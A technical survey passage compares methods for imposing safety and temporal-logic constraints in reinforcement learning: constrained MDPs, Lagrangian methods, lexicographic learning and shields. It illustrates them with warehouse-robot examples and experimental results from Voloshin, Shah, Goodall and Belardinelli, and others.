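A limit on an average permits violations in individual runs. Under the 5% limit, one shift in twenty may end in the hazard zone. If the cost counts each step spent in the zone, a limit of 1 per shift equally allows a robot that spends one step there every shift and a robot that spends 100 steps there in one shift out of a hundred. In *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*, Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2022) consider such limits inappropriate for safety-critical problems and add that people find the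 thresholds hard to set and interpret.

Discounting makes the limit looser still. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that is certain to enter the hazard zone at step 500 has an expected cost of about 0.007, which is within a limit of 0.01. Goodall and Belardinelli also point out that discounted costs are poorly suited to constraining long-run behaviour.

A limit of zero on an undiscounted cost rules out violations in individual runs, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is positive with probability zero. But if every available policy carries some risk of a violation, no policy meets the limit and the problem has no solution. For example, a robot that starts its shift on an oily floor may have no risk-free policy.

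### The best reward among policies that satisfy the formula

Voloshin and colleagues replace the limit with a temporal-logic formula. Their agent considers only the policies with the highest probability of satisfying the formula and picks the one with the lowest cost. The formula describes the task, so the cost can measure something else, such as energy or time.

To motivate this, they give an example in which a sender chooses between two routes for a packet. On the first, a hacker always reads the packet and passes it on. On the second, a hacker steals it with probability p, and otherwise it arrives unread. The specification forbids interference, so the second route is right. Suppose the average cost is R once the packet has arrived and S once it has been stolen. The expected average costs of the routes are then R and pS + (1 − p)R. The second is lower only if R is larger than S, so the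 designer would have to assign arrival a higher cost than theft. The example is a better argument against costs without memory than against scalar costs in general. A reward machine that assigns a cost of 1 to every step after any interference ranks the routes correctly, with average costs of 1 and p.

Their algorithm assumes a simulator that the learner can start from any state, and a known lower bound β on every nonzero transition probability. It then works as follows:

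1. Sample every action in every state of the product MDP a number of times proportional to 1/β, which is enough to reveal, with high confidence, which transitions are possible.
2. Find the accepting end components of the product.
3. In each of them, find the cheapest policy that still visits an accepting state infinitely often.
4. Find the route from the start that is most likely to reach one of these components, and among equally reliable routes the cheapest.

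With high probability, the result is within chosen tolerances of the best satisfaction probability and the best cost. The lower bound β avoids the impossibility results for LTL, just as a known minimum probability settled the example with the two levers. The guarantee requires many samples. Halving the tolerance on the satisfaction probability multiplies one term of the required sample size by 16. In a small Pacman game, where the agent had to collect food and avoid a ghost, the theory required about 350 samples of each action in each state just to find the end components, but the algorithm found a good policy after 11. Goodall and Belardinelli object that a simulator that can start in any state breaks the usual assumptions of reinforcement learning. However, using one means that the dangerous samples come from a simulation.

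Putting the formula first can cause long delays. Suppose the robot has to satisfy GF A, each step of waiting uses 1 unit of energy, and a round trip to A takes ten steps at 5 units each. A robot that waits k steps between trips uses an average of (k + 50)/(k + 10) units per step, which is 3 for k = 10 and 1.04 for k = 1,000. Longer waits use less energy per step and satisfy the formula equally well, so minimising energy pushes the robot to visit A as rarely as the algorithm permits. Voloshin and colleagues acknowledge that their policy for a robot walking between an office and a coffee room may take exponentially long to complete one loop. They suggest adding time limits to the formula or using a cost function that favours quick returns, either of which the designer has to specify.

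### Folding the formula back into the reward

Shah and colleagues pursue the same goal without a simulator, in environments with continuous states and actions. They replace the satisfaction probability with a proxy value V, in which each visit to an accepting state earns a reward and only those visits discount later ones. They then combine V with the expected reward R from the environment:

maximise R(π) + μV(π)

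A policy can satisfy an ordinary constraint with slack, which is a reason to lower the multiplier, but here no policy can exceed the maximum of V. Shah and colleagues can therefore fix the multiplier μ at any sufficiently large value instead of raising and lowering it.

How large depends on a gap. Assume that every policy that fails to maximise V falls short of the maximum by more than ε. If each reward lies between R_min and R_max and the discount factor is γ, no policy can earn more than (R_max − R_min)/(1 − γ) above another. Falling short on V costs more than με, so it can never pay off if

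μ > (R_max − R_min) / (ε(1 − γ)).

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the multiplier has to exceed 10,000. Ranked formulas need large weights for the same reason, with the smallest difference between two satisfaction probabilities in place of ε. The designer doesn't know either quantity.

The gap usually doesn't exist if policies can randomise, because a randomised policy can fall short of the maximum by an arbitrarily small amount. Shah and colleagues note that their assumption is sufficient but not necessary, and a large multiplier can work without it. But with continuous actions there may be no large enough multiplier, just as no safety weight was large enough to stop the robot that could choose its speed.

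In practice, the multiplier μ is treated as a setting to tune. In the test where an agent had to circulate among three coloured regions while small purple patches offered extra reward, agents with a multiplier of 100 or 200 never completed a circuit and earned 63 and 70 from the patches. With 300 or 400, they completed about two circuits and earned 37 and 34. The constraint therefore took effect somewhere between 200 and 300, and the designer could not have predicted that threshold from the theory. Keeping the environment's reward in the objective did help agents earn more from the patches. Agents trained on both the formula and the reward completed 2.0 circuits and earned 45, compared with 2.2 circuits and 27 for agents trained on the formula alone.

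Ikemoto and Ushio applied Lagrangian relaxation to STL constraints in 2022, though Shah and colleagues note that the method has no guarantees. Automaton Constrained Q-Learning, from 2025, uses shaping and penalties. According to Goodall and Belardinelli, these make the optimal policy safe once learning converges, but give no explicit guarantee during learning.

### Learning one priority at a time

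Lexicographic learning ranks objectives by priority instead of weighting them against each other. A version based on action values keeps one table per priority. If safety ranks first and patrolling second, the agent lists the actions in each state whose safety value is within some tolerance of the best, removes those that fall short on the patrol, and uses the next priority to choose among the rest. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms based on action values and others that adjust the policy directly, proves that they converge to lexicographically optimal policies, and uses them to impose safety constraints. Convergence concerns the end of training, so the agent may still violate its first priority many times before then.

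The tolerance keeps small errors in the safety estimates from overriding the lower priorities, but it also permits small, real losses of safety. In the warehouse, each crossing lowers the probability of staying safe by 0.001. The robot never crosses if the tolerance is 0.0005, but if the tolerance is 0.002, it may cross every time because each crossing is within the tolerance. Its risk over a shift is then 9.5% again. A probabilistic shield with a threshold on each decision has the same flaw. The two methods are nearly the same, except that the lexicographic agent learns the risks and the shield's designer calculates them.

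A suitable tolerance is larger than the estimation errors and smaller than the smallest difference that matters. To estimate a slip probability of 0.001 to within about 0.0005, the robot needs around 16,000 crossings, about 16 of which end in the hazard zone.

Bozkurt and colleagues used this kind of filtering in 2021 for a safety requirement, an LTL formula and an ordinary discounted reward, in that order of priority. As Hahn and colleagues describe it, the Q-table for each level restricts the actions open to the levels below. The method allows only one general formula, because several recurring requirements can need extra memory. For example, a robot that has to keep visiting both A and the charger must remember which it visited last, and separate tables don't record that. Hahn and colleagues suggest using their weighted reward to merge all the formulas into one objective at the top, with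 a filter to add the discounted reward below it.

Filtering actions works better for safety than for liveness. A robot that always takes an action with the highest safety value keeps its risk at the minimum, but a robot that always takes an optimal action for F charge may never charge. From any cell where it can still reach the charger with certainty, waiting one step leaves the probability of charging at 1, so the filter allows waiting as well as setting off. If a lower priority rewards waiting, the robot waits at every step. Discounting the top priority breaks the tie in favour of setting off, but only slightly. With a discount factor of 0.99999, one step of waiting lowers the value by 0.001%, which is within a tolerance of 0.0005.

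### What lexicographic policies keep and constrained ones lose

A theorem in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* guarantees a deterministic, memoryless policy that is lexicographically optimal from every start. The theorem requires discounting at every level, so the F charge example doesn't contradict it. Constrained MDPs have no such guarantee, even with discounting.

The warehouse with two junctions shows why. Each shortcut still has a 20% risk but is now also faster than the safe route, and the limit on total risk is again 10%. If the robot is equally likely to start at either junction and time matters most at junction 1, the best policy takes the shortcut there and the safe route at junction 2, for a total risk of 10%. If the robot always starts at junction 1, that policy has a 20% risk and breaks the limit, so the best policy takes the shortcut only half the time. The right action at junction 1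 therefore depends on how often the robot starts at junction 2, and the best policy may have to choose at random.

Shakerinava and colleagues trace this difference to the axioms of expected utility. Lexicographic preferences violate only continuity, whereas a constrained MDP also violates independence, the rule that mixing each of two lotteries with the same third one doesn't change which is better. For example, the shortcut is worse than the safe route because it breaks the limit, but mixing each equally with the safe route reverses the order, because the mixture containing the shortcut stays within the limit and is faster.

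A warehouse manager who watches the robot at junction 1 sees it accept a 20% risk, twice the limit, and the only justification is that it would have been careful at junction 2. A lexicographic robot that puts safety first takes the safe route at both junctions, from any start. When some risk is unavoidable, the lexicographic robot still has a best policy, the one with the least risk, whereas the constrained problem may have no solution. For a path planned around an unsafe region, the paper finds that a constraint with a limit of zero and lexicographic optimisation give the same path.

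### The delivery robot under each method

On the risky route between A and B, a fixed penalty leads to 100 crossings if it is below 999 and none if it is above. A Lagrangian method with a 5% limit targets an average of 50 crossings. A lexicographic agent with a fine enough tolerance eventually stays on its own side, but typically slips several times while learning to do so. With a classical shield, the robot stays on its own side from the first step of training, because the shield's model includes slipping as a possible outcome.

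| | Large weights | Lagrangian methods | Lexicographic learning | Classical shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it keep the priorities? | For the best policy, if the weights are large enough | No, reward can use up the whole risk allowance | Yes, up to the tolerance | Puts safety first, but doesn't rank the rest |
| Is the robot safe during training? | No | No | No | Yes, if the model and labels are right |
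| What model does it need? | None, but suitable weights depend on unknown probabilities | None | None, but a suitable tolerance depends on unknown probabilities | The possible outcomes of each action |
| Does it cover liveness? | Yes | Only through a proxy such as V | In part, since a tolerance can permit endless waiting | No, except for requirements with deadlines |
| What can still go wrong? | Small weights reverse the ranking, and huge ones drown out the lower priorities | Single runs violate the requirement, and the policy may oscillate | Small risks add up | The robot may stand still, or be unsafe once the shield is gone |

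The table describes the basic form of each method, so it leaves out probabilistic shields and shields for GR(1) specifications. All four methods depend on a correct hazard detector.

For this robot, combining methods looks better than using any one alone. A classical shield can enforce G ¬hazard, and a floor plan with the slippery cells marked may be a sufficient model for it. Large weights can then rank the patrol above charging, since a wrong weight there reduces deliveries but doesn't send the robot into the hazard zone.

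### Experiments that compare the methods

Goodall and Belardinelli compared their learned shield with several constrained methods. The table below covers the four tasks on which they also ran a shield given the exact transition probabilities. The learned shield estimates the risk of each action without a model. The fixed multiplier is Q-learning with a hand-set penalty of 100 in media streaming and 10 in bridge crossing. PPO-Lagrangian adjusts its multiplier during training, and constrained policy optimization (CPO) restricts each policy update to stay within the cost limit. Each cell gives the share of safe episodes, then the reward, for the last 100 training episodes, averaged over ten runs.

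| Task | Required safety | Learned shield | Fixed multiplier | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | 0.961; −21.7 | 0.975; −22.3 | 0.990; −25.0 | 0.957; −23.2 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 0.998; 1.00 | 0.998; 1.00 | 0.959; 0.00 | 0.982; 0.00 |
| Colour bombs | 0.99 | 0.979; 26.5 | 0.947; 22.4 | 0.968; 19.1 | 0.974; 11.3 |
| Mini Pacman | 0.99 | 0.894; 0.91 | 0.883; 0.93 | 0.891; 0.98 | 0.973; 0.49 |

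The fixed multiplier did better than its theory would suggest. Of the study's nine tasks, it met the requirement in the four that required 95% or 96% safety and in none of the five that required 99%. The learned shield met it in the same four and in one of the five. Goodall and Belardinelli write that their method matched the constraint in almost all cases, which overstates its results on the stricter tasks. In Mini Pacman, knowing the exact probabilities made far more difference than using a shield. The shield with exact probabilities kept 99.7% of episodes safe, while the learned shield kept 89.4% safe, about the same as PPO-Lagrangian.

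A hand-set multiplier is also fragile. When Goodall and Belardinelli added automated shaping to the cost in one of the colour-bomb tasks, the fixed-multiplier agent adopted the safest possible behaviour and received no reward. A different form of shaping improved both its safety and its reward.

In tasks with camera images, they compared a neural-network version of the shield with an augmented Lagrangian method built on the same learning algorithm. In three simulated driving tasks, the Lagrangian agents earned more reward but had higher violation rates:

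| Task | Lagrangian: reward | Lagrangian: violation rate | Shield: reward | Shield: violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, easier course | 19.1 | 0.011 | 17.3 | 0.005 |
| Point robot, harder course | 12.7 | 0.034 | 7.9 | 0.021 |
| Car | 11.2 | 0.044 | 7.6 | 0.004 |

Goodall and Belardinelli suspect that the fluctuating penalty made it harder for the Lagrangian agents to reduce violations. Part of the difference may also come from the settings, since the Lagrangian agents had a limit on total cost and the shield had a 1% threshold on the risk of each step.

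In the submarine game Seaquest, the results depended on the rule. Under a rule that combined surfacing only with a diver, keeping enough oxygen and avoiding enemies, the Lagrangian agent earned 706 points and violated the rule about twice as often as the shielded agent, which earned 3,140. It also earned fewer points and violated the rule more often than an unconstrained agent, which earned 2,440. Under the rule that the submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, the Lagrangian agent had the lowest average violation rate, slightly below the shielded agent's, but it earned 580 points while the shielded agent earned 2,700.
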